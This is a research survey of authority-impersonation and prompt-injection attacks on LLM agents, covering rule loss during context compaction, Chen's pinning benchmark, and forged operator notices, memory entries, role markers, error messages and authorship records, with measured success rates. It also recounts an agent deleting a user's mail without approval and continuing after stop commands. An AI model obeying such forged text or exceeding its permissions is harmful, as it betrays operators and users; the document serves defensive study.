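# Authority impersonation against pinned text policies in LLM agents, and the case for out-of-band authority

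## How an agent receives its rules, its orders and its data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it send email, read files, query a database or move money. It works in a loop, in which it picks an action, gets the result and picks the next action. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model reads, runs the tools and manages the agent's memory. The organisation that deploys the agent, called its operator, sets rules for it, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain recipients.

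Many of these rules reach the model as plain sentences, in the same stream of text as the user's requests and the web pages, emails and files that the agent opens. A stranger who can write one of those pages, emails or files can include a sentence that looks like one of the operator's. Authority impersonation is an attack in which someone makes text look as if it comes from a source entitled to change the agent's rules or orders. Some papers call it operator impersonation or authority spoofing.

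*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant whose only standing rule is never to send email outside the company. When an employee asks it to forward a contract draft to an outside lawyer, it refuses and routes the message internally instead. In an extension of that example, the assistant opens a document during another task that falsely says the operator has lifted the rule and now allows external email. The employee, who has no power to change the rule either, asks again for the draft to go to the lawyer. Whether the assistant sends it depends on whether the model treats the notice as coming from the operator.

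### One cycle of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the office assistant it would run like this:

1. The harness builds a list of items: a system message with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the standing rules, some facts about the working environment and, last, the employee's request.
2. A server joins the list into one prompt and converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary.
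3. The model produces new tokens. They form either a reply to the employee or a tool call, which is a structured piece of text with the name of a tool and its arguments, here an email tool with a recipient, a message and an attachment.
4. The harness reads the tool call and runs it. The model itself sends nothing.
5. The harness appends the call and its result to the old prompt and submits the whole thing again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the employee instead of another call.

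Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless. Each request carries the whole conversation so far, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A rule in the prompt therefore has an effect only if its text is included in every request and the model reads it and acts on it. In step 4, by contrast, ordinary code holds the recipient's address before anything has left the company, and that code could refuse to send the email whatever the model has concluded. A program that checks every call in this way is called a reference monitor.

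### Roles are labels inside the sequence

Each message in the list carries a role. In Codex the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority, and OpenAI's documentation of its harmony message format ranks tool output below all of them. The application, rather than the model, assigns the role, as OpenAI (2024) specified.

An LLM usually has one input, unlike a web form, which has separate fields for a name and an address. The software turns the list of messages into a single sequence by applying a chat template, a set of formatting rules that puts special marker tokens around every message and writes the role as an ordinary word just after the opening marker. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, because each model's template is set during its training.

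The markers have one real security property: only the template can insert them. If an email contains the same characters, the tokenizer turns them into plain text tokens. A model could thus always find the true source of a passage by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the role that follows, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. The models they tested do not reliably do this. In ordinary training data, the markers and the writing style nearly always agree, since short requests tend to come from users and structured data from tools. A model that relies on style does about as well on such data as one that relies on markers, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the safer method. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that style, or even a bare statement about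 who is speaking, can outweigh the marker.

The model also learns what each role means through training. AI companies train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions override the user's when they conflict, and the user's override anything in a tool's output. The model should treat text labelled as tool output as information, never as instructions. OpenAI calls its version the chain of command and gives every instruction an authority level. The hierarchy resembles a computer's permission system, but it is only a learned tendency, whereas an operating system that denies a user access to a file does so every time. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that treats an untrusted instruction as authoritative may violate policies and go against what the developer and the user intended.

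Genuine permission changes travel through the same sequence. When someone changes the sandbox or approval settings in the middle of a Codex session, the harness appends a new developer message and leaves the earlier one unchanged, mostly because a change near the start of the prompt would discard computation that the server could otherwise reuse. It is therefore normal for a model to see a later message that supersedes an earlier one, and a false notice that the operator has lifted a rule has the same form. In the prompt, the genuine update differs from the false one by its role label, which models follow unreliably.

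### Why rules sit in ordinary context

The system message would be the safest place in the prompt for the office assistant's rule. In Chen's scenario, the rule is elsewhere. It came from a policy document, the workspace memory or an earlier turn of the conversation, and the harness is not guaranteed to preserve it.

One reason is that different parties control different channels. In the Codex setup that Bolin describes, the server determines the content of the system message, and the client supplies the instructions and tools that follow it. Chen likewise notes that only an operator who controls the system prompt can use the system channel. A company that buys a finished assistant may be able to add only memory entries and documents.

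In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an operator can append text to the system prompt, but according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* the addition applies only to that invocation. For lasting instructions, Anthropic provides plain text files that the harness loads at the start of each session, with separate files for the organisation, the user and the project. Some rules load only when the agent opens matching files, which saves space. Anthropic suggests putting security policies and compliance requirements in the organisation-wide file, but the content of these files arrives as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic's documentation describes it as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance.

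Software also cannot check every rule. Anthropic's guidance is to put blocked tools, commands and file paths in settings that the client program enforces, and to leave reminders about data handling and compliance in the text file. A rule like "Handle customer data with care" has to be written as text because no setting can express it. But a few lines of code could check the ban on outside recipients by comparing the recipient's domain with a list, so an operator can choose whether to leave that rule in text.

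### Why long sessions lose their beginnings

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin writes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each result lengthens the prompt. Harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with something shorter, usually a model-written summary. Codex now does this automatically once the token count passes a limit. According to Anthropic, compaction in Claude Code works the same way even for models with a window of one million tokens. Some practitioners compact far earlier than they must, and Chen cites reports of a trigger at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

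The summary is meant to let the task continue, so the summariser may leave out a standing rule that dates from the start of the session and has nothing to do with the current step. Chen measured a sharp rise in forbidden actions when this happens. In Claude Code, whether a rule survives compaction depends on where it is stored. The harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction and puts it back into the context. Rules tied to particular file paths are summarised with everything else, and a rule that the user only typed into the conversation can be lost entirely. Other systems deliberately restore a policy's exact wording after every compaction, which is called pinning.

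### Planted text, and what the attacker controls

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions or false data in material that an agent will read. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that handles someone's email. It receives a message, addressed to the assistant, telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address and then delete them, along with the message. The assistant complies. The attacker only had to send an email, which the harness put into the prompt as data and the model treated as an order.

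The false notice in the office example changes what the assistant treats as allowed, without ordering it to do anything. The harm comes when the employee next makes an honest request to email the draft to the lawyer. A defence that looks for actions the user never requested would not flag this email. The email is wrong only because the operator has forbidden it, and the assistant no longer follows that prohibition.

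Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, writes that the adversary "controls content, not code". The content may be a web page, an email, a support ticket, a product description, the output of an earlier tool call or a message from another agent. Chen assumes nearly the same attacker, who can supply tool outputs and retrieved documents but cannot touch the model, the system prompt or the compaction procedure. For the office assistant, the attacker may write every word of the document and copy the operator's tone and formatting. The attacker cannot alter the model, the harness code, the tools or the system message, and does not hold any of the operator's secret keys.

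When the harness compacts the session, the summariser also reads the attacker's document, so an attacker can influence the summary without changing any code. Researchers differ in which characters they let the attacker use in their experiments. Edelman and colleagues allow any characters in a tool's output, which they acknowledge is more permissive than usual, since real tools can filter or escape suspicious strings.

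The threat model excludes administrators who maliciously edit the real policy and thieves who have the operator's login. Both have the operator's actual powers, so a better way to tell real notices from fake ones would not stop them.

### In-band and out-of-band authority

The office assistant's rule and the notice that lifts it are both sentences in the prompt. This kind of authority is in-band, meaning that somebody asserts it in the text the model reads, and the model has to judge the assertion from that text.

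Suppose instead that the operator keeps a list of permitted recipient domains in a configuration file, and the harness checks the list before sending any email. To lift the rule, the operator logs in and edits the file. Authority is now out-of-band, because it rests on a channel or a check that text in the context cannot write to. The author of the false notice may still get the model to propose an email to the lawyer, but the harness will block it because the list has not changed. Mellafe Zuvic gives a similar example with payments, where injected text can change the account number in a payout the model proposes but not the set of verified accounts the software checks it against.

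Telephone companies once faced a version of this problem. In the 1960s, as Schneier recounts, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, because commands to the telephone switch travelled along the same path as voices. John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a box of breakfast cereal made the right sound. Others faked the tones that signalled falling coins. AT&T could stop particular tricks by changing the tones or trying to keep them secret, but callers could still send commands over the voice line. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so callers' tones no longer controlled the switch.

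Schneier does not think that LLMs can simply do the same, because their usefulness depends on data changing what they do. That seems right for the model as a whole, but the objection is weaker against a smaller change. The assistant could still read anything, while one decision, whether email may leave the company, would be moved out of the channel that instructions and data share. Claude Code already has both arrangements. Its text files shape the model's behaviour, and its client enforces the permission settings "regardless of what Claude decides to do", according to Anthropic's documentation.

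## How pinning a policy works, and how a false operator notice defeats it

An operator who leaves the ban on outside email in text has to make sure the text is still in the context when the model acts. Pinning is meant to guarantee that. *Governance Decay*, a June 2026 preprint by Chen, contains the most direct test of pinning against a false operator notice. Chen measured how often compaction loses a rule, proposed pinning as the remedy, and then tried to defeat it.

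Agents lose rules outside the laboratory too. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. It then began clearing out old mail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that, by her account, the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop, so the lost instruction may not be the whole explanation.

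### The ConstraintRot benchmark

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, consists of simulated agent sessions. Each session opens with a message that sets a rule. A series of harmless tasks then makes the history long enough to need compaction. The session ends with a request that the agent can only fulfil by breaking the rule. The request contains all the data the agent needs and asks for a single tool call, so a lack of information can't explain why an agent doesn't make the call. A program reads the call's arguments, such as the recipient's address, and records a violation if the call would have the prohibited effect. The tool calls never run.

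There are nine tasks. Five use "soft" company rules, which a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them:

- no email to outside domains
- no purchases above $100
- no status reports by email
- no database operations outside one approved region
- no emails in languages other than English

The other four use "hard" safety norms, which models often follow without being told to. They forbid deleting production data, reading a private SSH key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logging.

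Chen ran seven models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under seven conditions. Each model attempted each task three times per condition, which makes 27 runs per model and condition and 1,323 in total. The main quantity, which Chen calls Governance Decay, is a difference between two violation rates for the same request:

decay = (violation rate after compaction) − (violation rate with the full history)

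### What happens to a rule during compaction

When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it in any run. After one compaction, the violation rate across all seven models was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never stated a rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. In a larger experiment with five of the models, the decay was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

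To find the cause, Chen had another model check whether each compacted context still contained the rule. This covered 405 runs on five models, including some runs with planted text meant to push the rule out. The agents broke the rule in 38% of the runs where the summary had dropped it, and in none where it had survived. A simple keyword search of the contexts from all seven models gave nearly the same result, with violations in 43% of runs where the rule was missing and 1% where it was present.

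A summary that omits the rule might be worse in other ways too, so Chen also edited summaries directly. With GLM-5.1, the violation rate was 60% when the summary lacked the rule and zero when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule every time in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, which is evidence against length as the cause. The model's good record in the main experiment depended on its own summaries. When it acted on a summary written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rule in 53% of runs.

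Violations of the soft rules rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for the hard norms. Violations of one soft rule, the office assistant's ban on outside email, rose by 62 points. A company's own rules are therefore the most exposed, because the model has learned nothing in training that would make up for their absence.

These rates depend on how severely the harness compacts. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15. Repeated compaction also raised violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Vaughan (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff*, reports that Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer similarly found that only 10% of safety-critical constraints survived five rounds. Chen also reproduced the effect with memory components from existing agent frameworks. Violations by DeepSeek's model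 reached 65% with a summarising memory in LangGraph and 100% with an AutoGen component that drops the oldest messages, in 20 runs each.

The effect of compaction depended heavily on the rule's position in the prompt. Chen delivered the same policy through four channels, using three models and the five soft tasks, and compacted the history each time. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message. The harness keeps the system message intact during compaction, so this result reflects what the software preserves and does not show that models give the system role more weight.

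### Constraint Pinning, step by step

Constraint Pinning, Chen's remedy, gives other rules the protection that the system message already has. It has four steps:

1. **Extract the rule.** The harness copies the rule into a separate buffer. This requires a rule that someone can quote, and Chen leaves unstated expectations out of scope.
2. **Exempt it from compaction.** When the history grows too long, the summariser shortens everything except the buffer.
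3. **Re-insert it.** After every compaction, the harness puts the exact wording back into the context.
4. **Check for it.** The harness checks that the rule still follows from the compacted context.

Pinning requires no retraining or other changes to the model or tools. The harness adds the pinned text once per compaction. The text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

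Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The result held even when an attacker planted material to make the summariser leave the rule out, because the pinned copy never passes through the summariser. A system message did equally well in a smaller comparison, but many operators cannot write to it. Chen also tried a prompt that marks outside material as untrusted data. Violations stayed at 43%, about the same as with no defence, because a warning about data cannot restore a rule missing from the summary.

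A defence could also reach 0% by making the agent refuse everything. To test for this, Chen gave three models seven requests that the rules permitted, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. The agents completed 99% of 84 runs with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full, uncompacted history, so pinning did not visibly reduce useful work.

### The stress test

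Chen then looked for conditions where pinning fails, using three models and the five soft tasks, with 60 runs per condition. The intervals below come from Wilson's standard formula, which treats the 60 runs as independent.

| Condition | Violation rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction without pinning | 50% | 38–62% |
| Pinned rule, no attack | 0% | 0–6% |
| Pinned rule among 15 distractor rules | 0% | 0–6% |
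| Pinned rule, with a notice in a tool output that the policy is rescinded, later summarised | 2% | 0–9% |
| Pinned rule, with a false operator update in recent context | 17% | 9–28% |
| The same false update, with the pinned rule labelled as not overridable | 10% | 5–20% |

The false update in the last two rows is worded as a policy change from the operator that supersedes pinned policies. It is in the recent part of the context, which the harness has not yet summarised. About 10 of the 60 runs with the update ended in a violation, compared with none without it. Chen then added a label to the pinned rule, stating that the operator had pinned it and that nothing in the conversation or in tool content could override it. About 6 runs still ended in a violation.

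The data are too limited to establish Chen's claim that the label halves the remaining failures. The difference is four runs, and the two intervals overlap for most of their length. If the label had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.

The runs are also not independent. Three models and five tasks make 15 combinations, which Chen must have run about four times each. If one model tends to follow the false notice on one task, most of its four runs on that task will fail, and the ten violations could come from as few as three combinations. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals indicate. The label may help, but the difference between 17% and 10% is too uncertain to rely on.

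The rise from 0% to 17% is better supported, though it was measured on three models and, as far as Chen describes it, with one form of notice. The notice also failed in most runs, but the operator of the office assistant is still at risk because an attacker can send the same document many times, or to many companies, at almost no cost.

One plausible reason the summarised notice did so much worse than the recent one is that compaction treats the attacker's text like any other text. The summariser may drop the notice or reduce it to a vague remark, while the harness restores the real rule word for word. A notice that arrives after the last compaction reaches the model with its wording and official tone intact. But the two notices also differed in content, and perhaps in their role labels, so the experiment cannot show that summarising made the difference.

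### Why a rule can be present and still lose

After a compaction, the office assistant's prompt holds the exact sentence banning outside email, a summary of the morning's work and a few recent messages, including the document with the false notice. Pinning has worked as designed, and a check for the rule's presence will pass. But the model still has to decide whether the rule or the later notice applies. If it accepts the notice as genuine, it can email the lawyer under what it treats as the current policy, so the attacker doesn't need to remove or alter the rule.

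Models can stop following a visible rule even without an attacker. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 of a conversation to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with rules that require an action stayed at 100%. Gamage's explanation is that an obeyed prohibition leaves no trace in the conversation, whereas a required action appears in the model's earlier replies and reinforces itself. Chen's models did better with a visible rule, but those sessions were not designed to test this. A text-only rule must therefore stay in the context to work, but staying there does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

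Two gaps in the stress test make the 17% hard to interpret. The first is that Chen does not specify message roles. Chen says the false update was in recent context, but not whether it was in a user message or a tool output, and does not give a role for the re-inserted rule either. If the update was in a tool output, a model that obeyed it violated the instruction hierarchy. A user message has more authority, and if the pinned rule was also in a user message, the hierarchy would give the model no reason to prefer the older rule.

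The message role also determines how far the result applies. If the notice was in a user message, the test gave the attacker more access than Chen's threat model allows, and the violation rate for a planted document could be lower. The summarised notice, which Chen does identify as a tool output, led to a violation in only about one of 60 runs.

The second gap is that Chen reports no test with a genuine update. A model that has to tell real notices from false ones can err by accepting a false one or by rejecting a real one. The stress test counts only the first kind of error, so a model that ignored every policy change would get a perfect score. In the test of permitted requests, the rules stayed the same throughout. That test shows that a pinned agent can still email a colleague, but not that it will start emailing the lawyer once the operator really has lifted the ban.

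An agent that perfectly obeyed the label Chen added to the pinned rule would also reject a real update that arrived as a message in the conversation. An operator could accept that and change rules only by editing the pinned buffer. The agent could then treat every notice in the conversation as void, without judging who wrote it. But the models with the labelled rule still acted on the false notice in about one run in ten. Chen concludes that the weakness is fundamental to any authority asserted in the token stream, but these 60-run tests can't settle a claim that broad.

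### SafeContext, an independent design

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes SafeContext, a pinning layer developed independently of Chen. The paper distinguishes three ways a rule can fail on its way into the prompt. The rule can disappear, survive in a weaker form, or keep its wording but become attached to the wrong person, object or condition.

Weakening was common. In an audit of cases where the history had overflowed, at most 4.5% of the contexts for two of the three main models kept a version of the rule that allowed and forbade the same actions as the original. This supports pinning the exact wording, since a summary can mention a rule and still permit actions the original forbids.

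At every turn, SafeContext sorts incoming text into policy and data. It reserves part of the token budget for the policy text so that data cannot push it out, and shortens the rest in the usual way. When the prompt gets crowded, it can repeat short reminders of the rules near the final request. An audit step checks whether each rule still applies to the right things.

Santos-Grueiro's results look much worse than Chen's. Santos-Grueiro tested three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) with only 260 tokens for the entire prompt. The main measure was the share of answers that an automated judge found to respect every applicable rule. Averaged over the cases of lost and weakened rules, that share was about 2.7% without SafeContext, 6.1% with pinning and reminders, and 6.7% with a version that also reused the pinned text between turns.

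This small gain mostly vanished when Santos-Grueiro compared SafeContext with a better form of compaction, which writes the rules it recognises into a separate, explicit block before summarising the rest. In that comparison, pinning with reminders changed the share by an average of −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.5. SafeContext added little because this compaction method already does much of what pinning does.

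The two studies' results are compatible because they tested different conditions. Chen used larger models, gave them one rule at a time and counted a single forbidden tool call. Santos-Grueiro used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, required them to follow several rules at once and gave them barely enough context to fit the task. Llama 3.1 8B also followed more of the same rules when they came last in the prompt, averaging 64–97% compared with 36–50% in the original order. Chen's 0% therefore applies to particular models and conditions, and pinning the same sentence may work far less well with a weaker model.

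SafeContext has not been tested against the attack that defeated Chen's pin. The adversary in Santos-Grueiro's study controls the amount and position of ordinary text, but never plants an instruction that competes with the policy. The version of SafeContext meant for deployment recognises policy partly by its language, using a light classifier and simple rules of thumb. A false operator notice is written to sound like policy, so the software might even pin the notice next to the rule it is meant to cancel. Santos-Grueiro did not test this, but recommends in a revised version of the paper that authority come from explicit provenance records rather than inferences from language.

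The revised paper also separates cases where the rule was missing from the model's input from cases where the rule was there and the model proposed the forbidden action anyway. A single violation rate combines the two. In a supplementary test on the three small models, pinning kept the policy intact in all 84 runs, but the models still proposed a forbidden action in 40.5% of them, although the final requests did not ask for one. The figure was 25% when the software cut off old text instead. Santos-Grueiro treats these runs as diagnostics, and they are too few and too closely related to show that pinning makes forbidden proposals more likely.

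Six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, did better. They proposed forbidden actions in 13.7% of 168 runs when the exact policy was repeated at the end of the prompt, about half the rate under truncation. In both groups, a deterministic guard outside the model checked the proposed actions against the policy and blocked every forbidden one.

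## What the injected text imitates

Chen's false operator update is one of several forgeries that can get around a pinned rule. An attacker can also write text that resembles a policy document, the start of a new message, an error report, an author's name or the agent's own notes. A model is supposed to obey none of them. The instruction hierarchy gives tool outputs no authority, and *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), reports that AI companies treat retrieved documents, uploaded files, automatically extracted memory and text quoted inside a user's message the same way. An attacker who can write only to those channels therefore has to make the text look as if it came from somewhere else, or as if someone had already made the decision.

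These forgeries fall into six kinds, according to the signal they copy, though real attacks often mix them. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of published attacks by construction technique and found that most combine several, so few experiments measure one signal alone.

### Announcements from someone in charge

The simplest forgery is a plain statement that the operator, an administrator or a supervisor has decided something. It can arrive in an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model takes it for a message from that person. A pinned rule doesn't expose the forgery, because its wording can't show whether the operator has since changed the rule. Chen's update was a forgery of this kind and led to violations in 17% of runs.

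Some announcements claim an earlier approval instead of a new decision. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a manager's email assistant. The attacker posed as a colleague in human resources, asked for a short confirmation, and included a forged older email in which the manager seemed to say that her assistant handled such requests. The assistant accepted this false claim, repeating it without question and offering to send the confirmation, but it did not call the email tool. According to the paper, this was because the supposed permission was too narrow to cover the request.

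Other successful attacks never mention a change of policy. *MetaPI* (2026) describes one that used a note about an export format to disguise a change in how an agent handled email, and another that presented a switch to the attacker's address as a relocation approved by the delivery platform. The paper gives no count of how often each disguise worked. It judges them by the rule that control over a text field does not give anyone the right to change the user's deletion policy or delivery address.

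*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a claim of authority adds to the effect of an injected instruction. The researchers hid instructions in long documents and attributed some of the instructions to a senior engineer, a system administrator or another person with authority. Five small open models approved a code change in 34–57% of cases when the instruction was plain, and in 87–91% when it came with a claim of authority. The share of email summaries that contained the attacker's link rose from 21–42% to 70–83%. The claim of authority may not explain the whole increase, since the printed example for paper reviews also praises the paper and says the organisers have already accepted it. The models were also assessing documents, not using tools.

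The evidence for agents with tools is more limited. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an injected instruction succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when it claimed authority and in 5 of 20 when its wording was neutral. A helpful tone succeeded in 11 runs, and assigning the agent a new persona succeeded in 15. In this small test, claiming authority worked better than neutral wording, but not clearly better than other kinds of persuasion.

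To look for an explanation, Ye and colleagues wrapped one data-stealing command in 212 pieces of text, some of which simply stated that the command came from the user. They measured how strongly the model's internal state represented the command as a user's words. Attacks in the group with the weakest representation succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% in the strongest group. This is only a correlation, but it fits their finding that a bare statement about the speaker can outweigh the marker.

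### Policies planted in memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and some write them automatically from whatever they read. An attacker can exploit this with a document that presents a false procedure as established policy. For example, a network guide might describe how staff normally re-enter their passwords on a certain site. The agent stores the procedure because it looks like useful knowledge, even though the document contains no request to remember it and doesn't present it as a change.

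Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested this on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark contains 3,240 attacks of several types. The researchers inspected the agent's memory after one session, then opened another session with a related request and checked whether the false entry affected the response.

OpenClaw stored policy-like falsehoods in 8% of tests and Hermes in 65%. Of the entries each system stored, 6% later influenced OpenClaw and 42% influenced Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent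 calls a search tool.

In Hermes, a stranger's sentence can therefore move from a document with no authority into the system prompt, one of the most authoritative places in the context. Pinning the real rule does not stop a contradictory entry from being saved to memory. If the harness reloads both in every session, the false policy becomes about as permanent as the real one.

The exact rates may not carry over to real deployments. Dash and colleagues used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, they also placed the attack text beside the user's request, labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent retrieve it.

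### Role markers and speaker labels

A more technical forgery copies the markers that separate messages in the prompt. The attacker puts them in a web page or other tool output so that the text after them looks like a new system or user message. If the model reads it that way, the forged message appears to have at least as much authority as a pinned rule in a user message, and it is more recent.

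Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, compared this attack with the same instructions in plain text. They used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks in which agents carry out simulated tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tools' outputs. Forged markers raised the average attack success rate across six open models from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent and from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo.

The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, success rose from 0% to 57% against GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's small increase to its chat template, which lacks strong markers to copy. They also forged whole conversations in which a user and an assistant seemed to agree on the harmful step. On InjecAgent, these conversations succeeded in about 8% of cases as plain text and 52% with forged markers.

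Markers copied from one model's template also worked against other models, and worked better when the two templates were more alike. The tokenizer turns typed markers into ordinary text, so they should have no special force, but this pattern suggests that models respond to text that merely resembles their markers. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

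A forged label can also mislead the summariser during compaction. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined this step in nine coding harnesses. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) flatten the conversation into a single string before summarising it and mark each speaker with an ordinary text label. The attack on these harnesses has five steps:

1. The attacker adds a line to a web page or file, with the label that the harness uses for the user. The line claims that the user has already approved a certain command.
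2. The agent opens the page, and the harness correctly records its content as a tool result.
3. At compaction, the harness flattens the conversation without escaping the label. The forged line now looks the same as a line that the user typed.
4. The summariser, whose job includes recording the user's wishes, lists the approval among them.
5. The harness discards the original conversation and places the summary in the new context as a user message.

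The other four harnesses (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep each message's role in a separate field that a web page's author cannot write to. Over 15 runs per harness, the summariser attributed the false approval to the user 87–100% of the time on the flattening harnesses and never on the other four. The forged label was the main cause. With pi's summariser, the same text succeeded in 87% of runs with the label and 6% without it.

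This result shows that compaction does not always weaken an attacker's notice. Chen's summarised notice almost always failed, and Dabirsiaghi's unlabelled text did about as badly. But when the notice has a forged label, compaction strengthens it by giving it the user's role and discarding the evidence of where it came from. None of the experiments included a pinned rule, but pinning would only restore the real rule next to an approval that appears to come from the user.

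An agent that has the false approval in its memory may still refuse to act on it. In sandbox tests, GPT-5.6 Terra ran the attacker's command in all five runs with about 26,000 tokens of history, but in only two of five with about 263,000. A real approval from the user produced the same results, so the model seems to have become more cautious about the command without detecting the forgery.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the full attack on pi itself. In three of six sessions, the agent refused the command before compaction and ran it afterwards. In five comparison sessions without the forged line, it kept refusing, but in a sixth it ran the command before compaction. These runs show that the attack can work on a real product, but they are too few to establish how often it does.

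The same method can add a rule as well as lift one. When a forged instruction placed a folder off limits, agents planned their work around it in 92% of runs, compared with 98% when the user had really given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. An attacker could use this to steer a code review away from a file with a backdoor. As a fix, Dabirsiaghi proposes that the harness escape the labels before it flattens the conversation.

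### Error messages

Agents need to recover from failed tool calls, so they read error messages and often try the suggested fixes. An attacker can forge an error message that presents the harmful action as the fix. The agent then mistakes the instruction for a technical requirement. A pinned ban on outside email would remain visible, but the model might not treat a supposedly required diagnostic report as the kind of email the ban covers.

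*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a benchmark for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, included false errors as an attack. Patel and Pai (2026) studied them in more detail in *VATS*. They had four models act as a developer's assistant and forged the output of the assistant's code-search tool. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed workspace data to the attacker.

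The instruction succeeded in an average of 17% of tests when it was part of a normal search result and 50% when it was in the first forged error. Patel and Pai describe this as a threefold increase, but the effect differed by model. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, stayed at 0% for GPT-5.5, and fell from 67% to 0% for Qwen3-Coder.

They then altered the error repeatedly and kept the most successful versions, until they had at least one that worked every time on each model. The paper's figure of "up to 100%" is therefore the success rate of the best versions they found. Across all roughly 40 versions, the success rates were 67% for GLM-5.1, 65% for Qwen3-Coder, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for GPT-5.5.

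Patel and Pai suspect that error messages carry an implicit authority that switches models into a problem-fixing mode, though they call that mode speculative. Their results give limited support to the claim about authority. The layout of the message mattered more than added signs of official status, which helped the attack only against the two more vulnerable models.

The attack failed completely against Gemini CLI and Codex, two finished products that run Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Both flagged the instruction as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai attribute the failure to the products' safeguards and to both having another way to search the code. In the tests that succeeded, the assistant's instructions contained no rule against sending data out, so *VATS* does not show whether a forged error would defeat a pinned rule.

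### Authorship and completed checks

Tool outputs often mix facts from a reliable service with text from strangers. When an agent fetches a discussion from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, GitHub supplies each author's name and role, and the commenters supply the text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, forged the data that should come from the service. Their attacker writes a comment that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a different author. Conventional software would still parse this as one comment, but a model often treats it as two, even if the tool has escaped the punctuation between records or the attacker has used the wrong punctuation.

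The researchers demonstrated the attack on products in current use:

- **A false author.** A developer asks Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment contains what looks like a second comment, from a maintainer, and the agent runs the stranger's command.
- **A false check.** A developer asks one of the same three agents to review a code change and merge it if it is safe. The change's description contains a forged record of the agent fetching harmless code. The agent reviews that code and merges the real, malicious change without having looked at it.
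- **A false button.** A user asks Claude in Chrome, Antigravity or Nanobrowser to summarise product reviews. One review imitates an entry in the agent's list of buttons, and the agent clicks "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews.

The false button exploits the same confusion between a service's data and a stranger's text, although it involves no claim of authority. It failed against the ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily predict.

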